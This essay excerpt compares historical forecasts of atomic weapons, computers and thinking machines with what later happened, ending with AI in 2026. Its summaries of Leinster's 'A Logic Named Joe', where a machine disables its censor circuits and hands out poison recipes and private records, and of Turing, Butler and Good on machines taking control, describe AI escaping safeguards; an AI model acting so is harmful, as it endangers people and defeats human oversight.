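In a preface of 1921 Wells admitted that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". Some of his dates were close, but he does not seem to have calculated them with much care. Holsten's discovery falls in the year when someone first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and atomic power stations appear in 1953, a year before a Soviet reactor began supplying a public grid. But Wells explained that he had set the war in 1956 partly to give the chemists time, and that even 2056 might not be too late. He also has French factories producing 30,000 atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before the novel's first atomic engine.

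### What Szilard took from Wells

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences* (1968), which his wife edited from tapes made around 1960, he recalled that it impressed him greatly but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". He wrote in his draft memoir *England 1933* (1967) that it had not occurred to him that he was reading a prophecy that might come true.

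In September 1933 Szilard was in London, where he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". As he crossed Southampton Row, he realised that an element whose nuclei gave out two neutrons for every one they absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if there was enough of it in one place. He didn't know of any such element. His first guess was beryllium, because its nucleus seemed heavy enough to fall apart, but that idea rested on a wrong published figure for the mass of helium.

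In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described the laws of a chain reaction and the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep the reaction going. He wanted the patent kept secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". British law then allowed a secret patent only if the inventor gave it to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

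On 21 December 1938, after experiments with indium had failed, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later the physicist Eugene Wigner told him about fission, and on 26 January 1939 Szilard cancelled the letter by telegram. In *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), another part of the draft, he recalled saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" On 3 March he and Walter Zinn showed at Columbia University that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. He tried to persuade other physicists to keep such results from the Germans, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs, and the Columbia group then did the same.

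There is good evidence that Wells influenced Szilard's wish for secrecy. Szilard gave the novel as his reason, and the sealed patent shows that he acted on it. In a 1934 letter, he also sent the industrialist Hugo Hirst some pages of the novel and suggested that writers might prove better forecasters than scientists. The tapes are weaker evidence, because Szilard recorded them after Hiroshima and may have remembered being more worried about bombs than he was. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought only of generating power at first.

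The evidence that Wells gave Szilard the idea of the chain reaction is much weaker. The Nuclear Museum says that the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy" in Szilard, but he said that it hadn't even made him wonder whether such things could happen. He credited Rutherford's speech with that, and neutrons appear nowhere in the novel. According to *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard had also read Wells's political tract *The Open Conspiracy* in 1928 and counted Wells among his acquaintances.

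Physicists would probably have found the neutrons from fission in 1939 even if Szilard had never read Wells. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia and Joliot's in Paris found them independently at about the same time as Szilard. This is only a partial comparison, since nobody can know how the 1930s would have gone without the novel.

Szilard's influence on the American government is harder to dismiss, because he prompted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium. The letter had little effect at first. Officials promised $6,000 for graphite, and Szilard recalled that no American experiment on a chain reaction was under way between June 1939 and April 1940.

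### When a vision helps to build its object

A prediction is a fair test of foresight only if the thing it describes would have happened anyway. If readers help to build a device because they read about it, its resemblance to the description may show how persuasive the writer was rather than how well the writer understood the future. Bell's forecasts of the telephone exchange raised a similar problem, since he was helping to build the system he described. Stories about machines might also raise this problem if they are used to train AI.

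Looking at features that readers could not control can reduce this problem. Reading Wells could influence Szilard's secrecy, for example, but not whether uranium burned for 17 days. World government is another useful check, because influential readers wanted this part of Wells's vision to come true and it still failed. After 1945 Szilard and many other atomic scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, much as the rulers at Brissago had intended, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

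Wells's correct predictions and the real bomb both owe something to the same research. Wells learned about the energy in heavy atoms from Soddy, who had helped to found the field in which the bomb's physicists worked. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* reprints a May 1914 review in which the reviewer had already traced Wells's bomb to Soddy's book. Wells still deserves credit for taking Soddy seriously, since Rutherford, who knew far more about atoms, called the idea of using this energy moonshine in 1933.

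### Radioactive dust and an enforced peace

Robert Heinlein published "Solution Unsatisfactory" in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in May 1941, when fission was public knowledge but nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction. In the story, an American project fails to make a usable uranium bomb and produces a deadly radioactive dust instead. The British drop it on Berlin, and Germany surrenders.

Manning sees that this victory cannot last, because other countries have physicists too and there is no defence against the dust. Heinlein compares the world to a locked room full of men with loaded pistols, each of whom lives only as long as the others choose not to shoot. The United States orders every other country to disarm, but the Eurasian Union, a successor to the Soviet Union, has also made the dust, and the two fight a four-day war. Manning then creates an international Peace Patrol, whose pilots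 enforce peace by threatening cities with dust and never serve over their own countries. When a new American president tries to take control of the patrol, Manning uses the pilots against Washington and becomes dictator of the world. Heinlein presents this outcome as unsatisfactory, as the title suggests.

The prediction of the weapon itself was mostly wrong. The United States later tested radiological weapons in Utah but never adopted them, because explosive bombs did more immediate damage and were easier to aim. The strategic reasoning still held because, like Lana's warning about airships, it did not depend on how the weapon worked. It depended only on whether one aircraft could wipe out a city, whether anyone could reliably stop it, and whether other countries could copy the weapon. Atomic bombs met all three conditions: one aircraft could carry out such an attack, no defense was reliable,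 and the Soviet Union ended the four-year American monopoly with its test of August 1949.

Heinlein's conclusion was less accurate than his premises. He expected either an enforced monopoly or a war of extermination, and missed the possibility that several armed states might deter one another. If a surprise attack would bring the attacker a gain of *G*, and the victim could retaliate with probability *s* and inflict a loss of *L*, the attack is worth making only if *G* is greater than *s* × *L*. If a first strike can disarm the victim, *s* is close to zero and every state has a reason to attack first, as in Heinlein's locked room. From 1960, missile submarines, which were hard to find, pushed *s* much closer to one. Retaliation could destroy most of a country's cities, so hardly any gain was worth the risk.

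The world has lasted more than eighty years in a condition that Heinlein thought could hardly last. This does not prove that deterrence will always work, or that it alone explains why no two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945. The formula assumes a calculating attacker and leaves out accidents and false alarms. The weapons also spread more slowly than Heinlein or Wells expected. Nine states now have them, and no armed group outside a state is known to have any.

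From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so it had the same opportunity that Heinlein gave Manning to force other countries to disarm. It did not do so. It had few bombs at first, and a tired public wanted its soldiers home. Heinlein reasoned well about what the weapon would make possible, but he overestimated how willing a government would be to use it this way.

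### A bomb from the library

Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", which *Astounding* published in March 1944, describes a partly realistic atomic bomb but includes hardly any strategy. On another planet, the Seilla are fighting the Sixa ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards), and a Seilla agent has to stop the enemy from using a uranium-235 bomb. A small explosive charge in the bomb breaks a cadmium barrier so that uranium powder can run together, and radium in a beryllium holder supplies the first neutrons. Real bombs also bring separate pieces of material together to start a chain reaction, but they do it far faster. Cartmill's loose powder would probably have blown itself apart before many of its atoms could split.

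The story alarmed American officials, who were secretly separating uranium-235 at the time. Counter-intelligence agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, who had supplied the physics, and found no leak. Campbell had relied on research published before wartime secrecy began, the kind Szilard had tried to suppress in 1939, partly because of what he had read in Wells.

"Deadline" shows how much an attentive reader could work out about atomic bombs from a library, but its politics are thin. The Seilla hold back from using such a bomb because they fear the reaction might spread and destroy the planet, not because the enemy might retaliate. Cartmill doesn't address what happens once both sides have one.

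The table scores all three stories as visions of nuclear weapons. A story in which someone drops a bomb to win a war gets half a point for main use, because that happened only in 1945 and states have since used the weapons mainly as threats.

| | Wells | Heinlein | Cartmill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Half | Wrong | Half |
| Main use | Half | Right | Half |
| Social effects | Wrong | Half | Wrong |
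| Total | 2 | 2½ | 2 |

Heinlein scores slightly higher than the others, although his weapon is the least accurate. He gets half a point for social effects because he foresaw the arms race and the lack of a defence but not the stalemate that followed. His lead is too small to mean much, and a single story is weak evidence of how good he was at prediction in general. He also had an advantage over Wells, who imagined the weapon before physicists knew that the neutron existed. By 1941 Heinlein could take uranium fission for granted and devote most of his story to what governments would do next.

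## Computers, as people expected them between 1945 and 1970

People who imagined new uses for computers in 1945 had the advantage that large calculating machines already existed, much as physicists had already discovered fission when Heinlein wrote about atomic weapons in 1941. Offices used punched-card machines, and a few laboratories had automatic calculators such as the Harvard Mark I. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were finishing ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Scaruffi's *A Brief History of Electrical Technology* reports that in 1940 mathematicians at a conference in New Hampshire operated a calculator in New York by teletype.

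Personal computers and computer networks came much later than the first computers. *To the First Generation*, a chapter of the historian Paul Ceruzzi's 1983 book *Reckoners*, dates the first commercial computers to 1951. Universities began letting several people share one computer from separate terminals in the early 1960s. The ARPANET, from which the internet grew, connected its first two computers in 1969, and hobbyists could buy a personal computer kit from 1975. A 1950 text about computers that solve equations is therefore an early forecast, while one about a computer in every home is an early vision.

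### A desk with a million books

In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush described the "memex", a desk that would hold a person's whole library. Bush, an engineer who had directed American scientific research during the war, worried that scientists published far more than anyone could find or read. He pointed out that Mendel's work on genetics had gone unnoticed for a generation.

The memex is a desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. Its owner keeps books, letters and notes inside it on microfilm, and types a code to project a page onto a screen. Pushing a lever to the right turns the pages one, ten or a hundred at a time. To add a handwritten note, the owner lays it on a glass plate and the desk photographs it.

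Bush assumed that film would one day shrink a page 100 times in each direction, or 10,000 times in area, compared with 20 times in each direction, or 400 times in area, for the microfilm of 1945. He calculated that a million volumes would then fit into one end of a desk, and that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would take hundreds of years to fill it. The two figures agree fairly well, since 5,000 pages a day for 200 years is 365 million pages, or a million books of 365 pages each.

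The new idea was the "trail". To join two documents, the owner displays them side by side, types a name for the trail and taps a key. The memex then marks each document with a pattern of dots encoding the other's number. A photocell can read the dots, so a single button brings up either document from the other. Bush imagined a man studying why the short Turkish bow had apparently done better than the English longbow in skirmishes of the Crusades. The man links an encyclopedia article to a history, adds his own comments and branches off into textbooks on elasticity. Years later he copies the trail for a friend, who puts it into his own memex.

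On the World Wide Web, which opened to the public in 1991, readers also jump from one document to another, but there are several differences:

| | Memex | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Where documents are | On film in the owner's desk | On computers all over the world |
| Who makes the links | The reader | Mostly the author of the page |
| Direction of a link | Both ways | One way |
| When a document disappears | The owner still has a copy | The link breaks |
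| How people share | They copy film and hand it over | They send an address |

Bush also thought alphabetical and numerical indexes were the main obstacle to finding anything, and that trails would get around them. Web users do follow links, but they usually start with a search engine, which relies on an index. In the late 1990s, Google's founders combined the two methods by using the links people had made to rank the pages in the index.

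In 1945, Vannevar Bush correctly predicted that new encyclopedias would appear with links running through them, as Wikipedia's do. He expected the owners of his proposed machine, the memex, to be lawyers, doctors, chemists and historians, and didn't consider that people might use such a machine to watch films or shop.

The memex is not a computer. "As We May Think" describes a separate arithmetical machine, which takes its instructions from "a whole roomful of girls" at keyboards, and Bush never combined the two. He mentioned magnetic dots on steel, close to how computers later stored documents, as a way to keep a department store's accounts. He liked that the dots were easy to erase, but pointed out that a photographic record could also be enlarged on a screen.

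The resemblance to the web is only partly evidence of foresight, because Bush's article may have helped shape the technology it described. Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated linked documents on a computer screen in 1968, had read the article in 1945 and credited it as an influence, much as Szilard credited Wells.

### A screen in every home

Bush's desk was not connected to anyone else's. In *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), by the American science-fiction writer Murray Leinster, every family has a connected machine called a "logic", which looks like a television with keys instead of dials.

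A user punches keys on a logic to request a television station, a friend's number, the weather, a share price or a fact about President Garfield's White House. The logic sends the request to the "tank", a large building full of recorded programmes and data, where relays find the answer and put it on the screen. Tanks across the country are connected to each other. Logics also keep accounts and do children's homework. A censor circuit blocks requests for anything dangerous or indecent on grounds of public policy.

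Joe is a logic with a manufacturing fault too small for any gauge to detect. He wants to be as useful as possible, so he switches off the censor circuits and has every logic in town offer to answer any question. One man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and receives a recipe for an undetectable poison. A fourteen-year-old boy learns to counterfeit money, and a drunk gets rich from a cure for drunkenness. There are 54 more robberies than usual in a day. Anyone who punches in a neighbour's name can learn her age, marriages and troubles with the police.

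The narrator, a repairman, begs the technicians to shut the tank down. One replies that the tank has done the computing for every business for years, and that without logics people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". The repairman then asks a coin-operated logic where to find Joe, the faulty logic, and locks Joe in his cellar.

The Computer History Museum compares logics with personal computers and tanks with data servers. But an ordinary logic depends on the tank for almost everything, so it is closer to a web browser than to the self-contained personal computers of the 1980s. Leinster was right that people would use one screen for television, telephone calls, news, shopping and reference. He was also right about three serious problems: strangers can look up personal details, children can find material meant for adults, and society cannot easily switch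 the system off. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Leinster was wrong about the relays and about the single Logics Company that makes and services the machines. The internet also had nothing like Joe's direct answers until the 2020s, when AI chatbots began to give them, usually with restrictions of the kind that Joe removed. The people in the story live much as Americans did in 1946, with the men at work and the women calling the butcher. In *Asking the wrong questions*, Leinster's grandson, Evans, writes that in the 1950s Leinster could not imagine why his daughter wanted a job.

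### Three computers for Britain

Several people who knew much more about computers than Leinster thought that a country would need only a few. The most famous prediction of this kind was probably never made. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, traced the remark back only to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, and the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal".

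IBM's explanation is that people misunderstood what Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in April 1953. He said that IBM had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If this is the origin, five was a sales estimate for one model, and Watson Jr. was explaining that it had been too low.

Greenspun (2023), in *Was Watson right about the number of computers*, asks whether the Watson quotation has come true, since five companies run the important computing clouds. It has only if a company's entire cloud counts as one computer, although each cloud consists of a vast number of separate machines. Readers matched predictions to inventions just as loosely when they saw both the telegraph and wireless in a pair of magnetic needles.

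*An Unclear View of the Future*, an encyclopedia note, attributes to Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, a 1947 statement that six computers could meet the needs of the United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but only for one special kind of use.

In a 1969 lecture quoted in *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008), Lord Bowden recalled asking the British physicist Douglas Hartree for advice after joining the computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Hartree told him that the three computers then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden was remembering a conversation from eighteen years earlier, but he said that Hartree used to tell the story at his own expense. History of Computer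 Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a 1963 Business Week report that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had likewise been that eight or ten machines would satisfy everyone.

### Why a few machines seemed enough

Ceruzzi examined this belief in his 1986 essay "An Unforeseen Revolution". He argued that the pioneers were mostly scientists and engineers who had built computers to solve their own equations. In his view, they therefore saw the computer as a better calculator and assumed that its buyers would use it for scientific arithmetic.

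Predictions that a country would need only a few computers were reasonable if the amount of calculation stayed fixed. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one artillery shell, and ENIAC needed about 30 seconds, so it was about 2,400 times as fast. Five ENIACs could therefore replace 10,000 people doing such work full time, with some capacity left over. The predictions failed because people found far more things to compute once computing became cheap.

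The engineers also had to recognise that a machine built for equations could do other work. In *Reckoners*, Ceruzzi explains why this was hard to see in 1946. Calculating a formula for ten different numbers takes the same steps each time. In a payroll, each employee's pay depends on overtime, insurance and tax, so the machine must keep choosing between formulas. Early calculators could make few such choices. Computers that stored their instructions in the same memory as their data could make them easily, and the first of these ran in 1948.

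Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that a simple machine with enough memory could carry out any computation that any other machine could. But according to Ceruzzi, few people at the post-war computer conferences knew who Turing was. As late as 1955, Aiken said it would be "the most amazing coincidence" if a machine for differential equations had the same basic logic as one that made out department-store bills. Cook (2021), in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*, points out that Aiken was talking about what was practical, not what was possible in theory. He was wrong about that too, because according to *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, a history of office computing, clerical and accounting work overtook science as the main use of computers in the mid-1950s.

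Bush had seen this more clearly in 1945. His article describes a department store where machines read punched cards identifying the customer, the salesman and the goods, update the accounts and print a bill each month. He thought there would always be plenty to compute "in the detailed affairs of millions of people".

The belief that only a few computers would be needed didn't last long. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises Schnaars and Carvalho's study of forecasts published from the mid-1940s to 1964. The study found that experts underestimated computers only before 1950. Expectations then became wildly optimistic, and turned realistic from about 1958 because sales had risen so fast. This is a fair correction to the legend of the short-sighted expert, but it concerns how many computers people would buy, which someone could forecast correctly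 while still expecting every computer to fill a room.

### Asimov's Multivac

In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), set in 2008, a computer called Multivac chooses a single American voter, questions him and works out from his answers how everyone else would have voted. In "The Last Question" (1956), Multivac's front panels run for miles.

Asimov had in mind a real machine, the UNIVAC that the television network CBS used on election night in 1952 to forecast the result from early returns. It predicted 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower, who won 442. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Computers*, the UNIVAC's programmers thought the landslide so unlikely that they changed the settings to get a different answer, which they later admitted. Asimov took a computer that could forecast an election from a few votes and reduced the number of votes to one, much as Le Guin said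 science fiction writers do.

Isaac Asimov expected computers to shrink, but far more slowly than they did. His story "The Last Question" begins in 2061 with the giant computer Multivac, and it is long after that date that a more powerful computer takes up only half of a spaceship.

The table scores the three writers' machines as visions of personal, networked computing.

| | Bush | Leinster | Asimov |
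|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Right | Right | Right |
| Form | Half | Half | Wrong |
| Main use | Half | Right | Wrong |
| Social effects | Half | Half | Wrong |
| Total | 2½ | 3 | 1 |

Bush loses half a point for main use because he thought only of reference and private files. Asimov's low score applies to Multivac in these two stories, where its main work is for governments and scientists.

### Sharing one large computer

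By 1960 the question had shifted from how many computers a country needed to how people would get to use one. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had tracked his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), he proposed that people should set the goals and ask the questions while a computer did this routine work immediately, in front of them. He considered a large computer too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he wanted many people to share it.

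Time-sharing made this possible by switching the computer between its users' programs so quickly that each person seemed to have it to himself. Licklider soon funded the idea as head of a computing office at the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. History of Computer Communications reports that he gave $3 million a year to a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that by 1967 the office was supporting more than a dozen time-sharing projects.

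In "The Computers of Tomorrow", published in The Atlantic in 1964, Martin Greenberger of MIT predicted that companies would use time-sharing to sell computing through a wire, as utilities sold electricity. He thought the service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964, when about four-fifths of American households had one. In August 2000, 41.5% of households had internet access, about half the share he had suggested, so his date was perhaps a decade too early.

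The same year, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a survey in which panels of experts estimated when various inventions would arrive. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who later ran the same ARPA office, published "The Computer as a Communication Device" in 1968, a year before the ARPANET's first link.

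| Forecast | Form: hit | Form: miss | Social effects: hit | Social effects: miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | Computer centres linked to each other and to distant users | Most people would depend on a large shared machine | Researchers hand routine work to computers | He considered scientists, officers and executives, and hardly anyone else |
| Greenberger, 1964 | Terminals at home connected to remote computers | A utility would do nearly all the computing | People shop from home | By 2000 people would understand themselves and society much better |
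| RAND, 1964 | Automated underground trains | A separate machine for each task | Governments collect tax by computer | Centralised wiretapping would come in 2030 or never |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968 | A network joining different kinds of computer | Users would sit at the consoles of shared machines | Communities form around "common interest" instead of location | Unemployment would disappear |

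Licklider and Taylor deserve less credit than they seem to for correctly predicting the network, because Taylor's office was paying to build it. They also said, partly as a joke, that unemployment would end because adapting the network's software would keep everyone busy forever. Their serious concern was whether being online would be a privilege or a right, and unequal access did become a political issue in the 1990s.

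RAND's experts had no such control over events. Evans reproduces their estimates for automation and finds that they often put the inventions in the wrong order. They expected household robots, automatic doctors and machine translation by 1990, but thought that sending a newspaper to a machine in the home might take until 2020. Newspapers were online by the mid-1990s, before robots could vacuum a floor. The wiretapping estimate was a worse mistake, since documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American and British agencies were already collecting communications in bulk. Evans jokes about the survey's date of 2020 for automated driving, but a driverless taxi service opened to the public in part of Phoenix that October.

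The survey had no entry for general-purpose computing, the internet or mobile phones. Evans thinks this omission matters more than any wrong date. The experts imagined a special machine to print newspapers at home, but people got computers that could show newspapers and do many other things. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) describe the computer as dissolving other technologies, sometimes leaving their outward form intact. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, noticed a similar gap in a collection of predictions from the magazine Popular Mechanics, whose writers foresaw video calls and newspapers by radio, but not software or the internet.

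A widely shared photograph said to show RAND's 1954 model of a future home computer is a fake, Snopes reports. Someone made it for an online competition by altering a picture of a submarine's control room.

### Cost and the personal computer

Greenberger and Licklider had a sound economic reason to expect people to share computers. Under Grosch's law, a rule of thumb from around 1950, a computer's power rose with the square of its price. A $1 million machine would be 100 times as expensive as a $10,000 one and 10,000 times as powerful. A hundred people sharing the larger machine would each pay $10,000, the same as for a small one, and get 100 times as much computing.

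Chips ended this advantage. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip had been doubling every year. He expected it to rise from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975. In 1971 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, put a whole processor on one chip, and by 1975 a hobbyist could buy a computer kit for about $400. In the 1950s a large computer had cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to encyclopedia.com's *Computers*. A small computer could now be worth owning even if it was slow, because it cost so little and its owner never had to wait for a turn.

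A common explanation for why forecasters missed the personal computer is that they based their predictions on existing computers. Bush and Leinster give this some support, since they came closest to the modern screen on a desk or in a living room and neither started from a computer. Bush started from a microfilm reader, and Leinster's narrator used to repair televisions. Hartree and Asimov started from real computers and expected a few machines or one enormous one.

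The explanation fits the 1960s less well, because by then some people foresaw computers at home. In 1962 John Mauchly, one of the designers of ENIAC, said there was no reason why an average boy or girl could not master "a personal computer". Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included home computers in their 1967 list of likely innovations. Mack's *Is specific technological progress predictable?* argues that people in big companies often miss new possibilities and that outsiders find them, but Mauchly had helped to build the machine that was supposed to have limited everyone's imagination.

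Licklider and Greenberger also imagined a large change in how people would use computers. Most computers in 1960 worked through stacks of punched cards while their users waited hours for a printout, and the two men imagined users conversing with the computer at a keyboard instead. But they assumed computers would stay as expensive as they were. Even Moore, who had the best evidence that prices would collapse, hedged his prediction that chips would lead to "home computers" by adding "or at least terminals connected to a central computer".

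Moore predicted home computers, or at least terminals connected to a central computer, and both arrangements now exist in some form. People own their phones and laptops, as Mauchly expected, but much of the computing happens in large data centres that companies rent out by the hour, as Greenberger expected. Under Grosch's law the two arrangements had looked like alternatives, but cheap chips made both possible.

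## Thinking machines in fiction and theory, compared with AI in 2026

By the 1960s, when most forecasters were asking how people would use computers, other writers had been asking for a century what machines might do if they could think.

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer and later a novelist, applied Charles Darwin's theory to machines. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals because people kept the best designs and improved them. He predicted that machines would eventually keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, and he recommended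 destroying every machine immediately.

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a whole country has followed similar advice after a professor's book persuaded its people. The professor answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which needs bees to reproduce just as machines need people. He also thinks that people already depend on machines so heavily that they would die out within six weeks of losing them. Butler was partly joking, but in a later preface he denied that he had meant to make Darwin look absurd.

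Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots are made of an artificial living substance, not metal. A factory mixes the substance in vats, makes organs from it and assembles them into workers who look human but lack anything a worker doesn't need, such as a wish to play the piano. The managers expect robots to abolish poverty, but people stop working and having children, and governments arm the robots as soldiers. After a scientist makes some robots more sensitive, they organise a worldwide revolt that kills everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

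Isaac Asimov was tired of stories about robot revolts, and in "Runaround" (1942) he gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The laws work like forces of different strengths. In the story, two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is weak because they gave it casually, and the builders strengthened the robot's self-protection because it was expensive. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the two balance, until one of the men puts himself in danger and the first law overrides the other two.

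### Turing, Wiener and Good

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a thinking machine by writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He warned that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. He also expected such a machine to make mistakes, because learned behaviour is never completely certain.

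Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of memory would do well in an "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. After five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025, and their questioners took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and his memory estimate was further off. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 2,800 times as much memory as he predicted.

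In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect them to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, worried that machines would do what people told them to do instead of what people wanted. In a 1960 article in Science, he compared them to the magic in old tales that grants a wish literally, with terrible results. A machine that learned to win war games, for example, might pursue victory even if that meant destroying the nation it was supposed to defend. Because machines act too fast for people to step in, he wrote, people must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

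Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. This does not answer Wiener's warning, which was about instructions that fail to express what the programmer intended.

In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control. He wrongly expected it to arrive before 2000, but his expectation that it would contain vast artificial neural circuits was a good guess about modern AI.

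### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell already had a working program when they predicted what computers would do within ten years. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 used rules of thumb to search for proofs, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. The predictions appeared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which Simon had presented at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967.

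| Prediction | Fulfilled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion unless the rules bar it | 1997 | Almost 40 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 2026 | Almost 69 years |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Perhaps 1997 | Perhaps 40 years |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet | – |

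IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, though the title was not at stake. A contemporary quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page remembered laughing at Simon's prediction "because I knew too much about chess". This critic was right to doubt the predicted date, but misremembered the speech as taking place in 1956.

The date for music is the least certain. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for one by Bach, but the listeners were not critics, and the program was imitating a composer whom critics already valued.

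In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. This arguably counts as the theorem, though people had suggested the result and the program only had to prove it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody had known whether they could. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects who should get credit for the discovery, but the theorem is certainly important. In November, people working with AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is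 about how prime numbers are distributed.

In their chess and theorem predictions, Simon and Newell were right about what machines could eventually do, but wrong to think that their own method was nearly enough. Deep Blue relied largely on examining about 200 million positions a second, and the mathematical agents of 2026 rely largely on neural networks trained on examples.

### What the machines of 2026 are like

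Today's leading AI systems first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train them to behave as assistants and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies run the systems in data centres and rent out access to them. Turing imagined typed conversations with a machine that had learned, which is much closer to today's AI than Čapek's factory workers or Asimov's metal robots. Asimov did anticipate the rental in one story, "Galley Slave" (1957), in which a company leases a robot to a university to proofread books.

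Turing was less accurate about which skills machines would learn easily. In a 1948 report he recommended starting with games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics, because a machine without a body could practise most of them. He thought language learning would be the most impressive of these, but that it probably depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible. Language models have since learned to write fluently from text alone.

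*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured where such systems are still weak. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four similar ones, that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question was included only if at least one AI model had failed it while the question was being developed, and at least three of four people had solved the first question in its group.

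The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four, and when each question was asked four times, these five models got all 16 answers right for only about 86% of the groups on average. Visual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

| | People | Models |
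|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

The two columns can be compared only by how they rank the categories, because people answered a larger set of candidate questions, all written to make models fail. People found vision easiest and mathematics hardest, and the models showed the opposite pattern. More reasoning did little to improve the models' vision scores. When Kelly and colleagues reduced one model's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and procedures but only 3 in vision. But the gap is closing. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistent on 90% of the vision groups, compared with 89% for reasoning and language.

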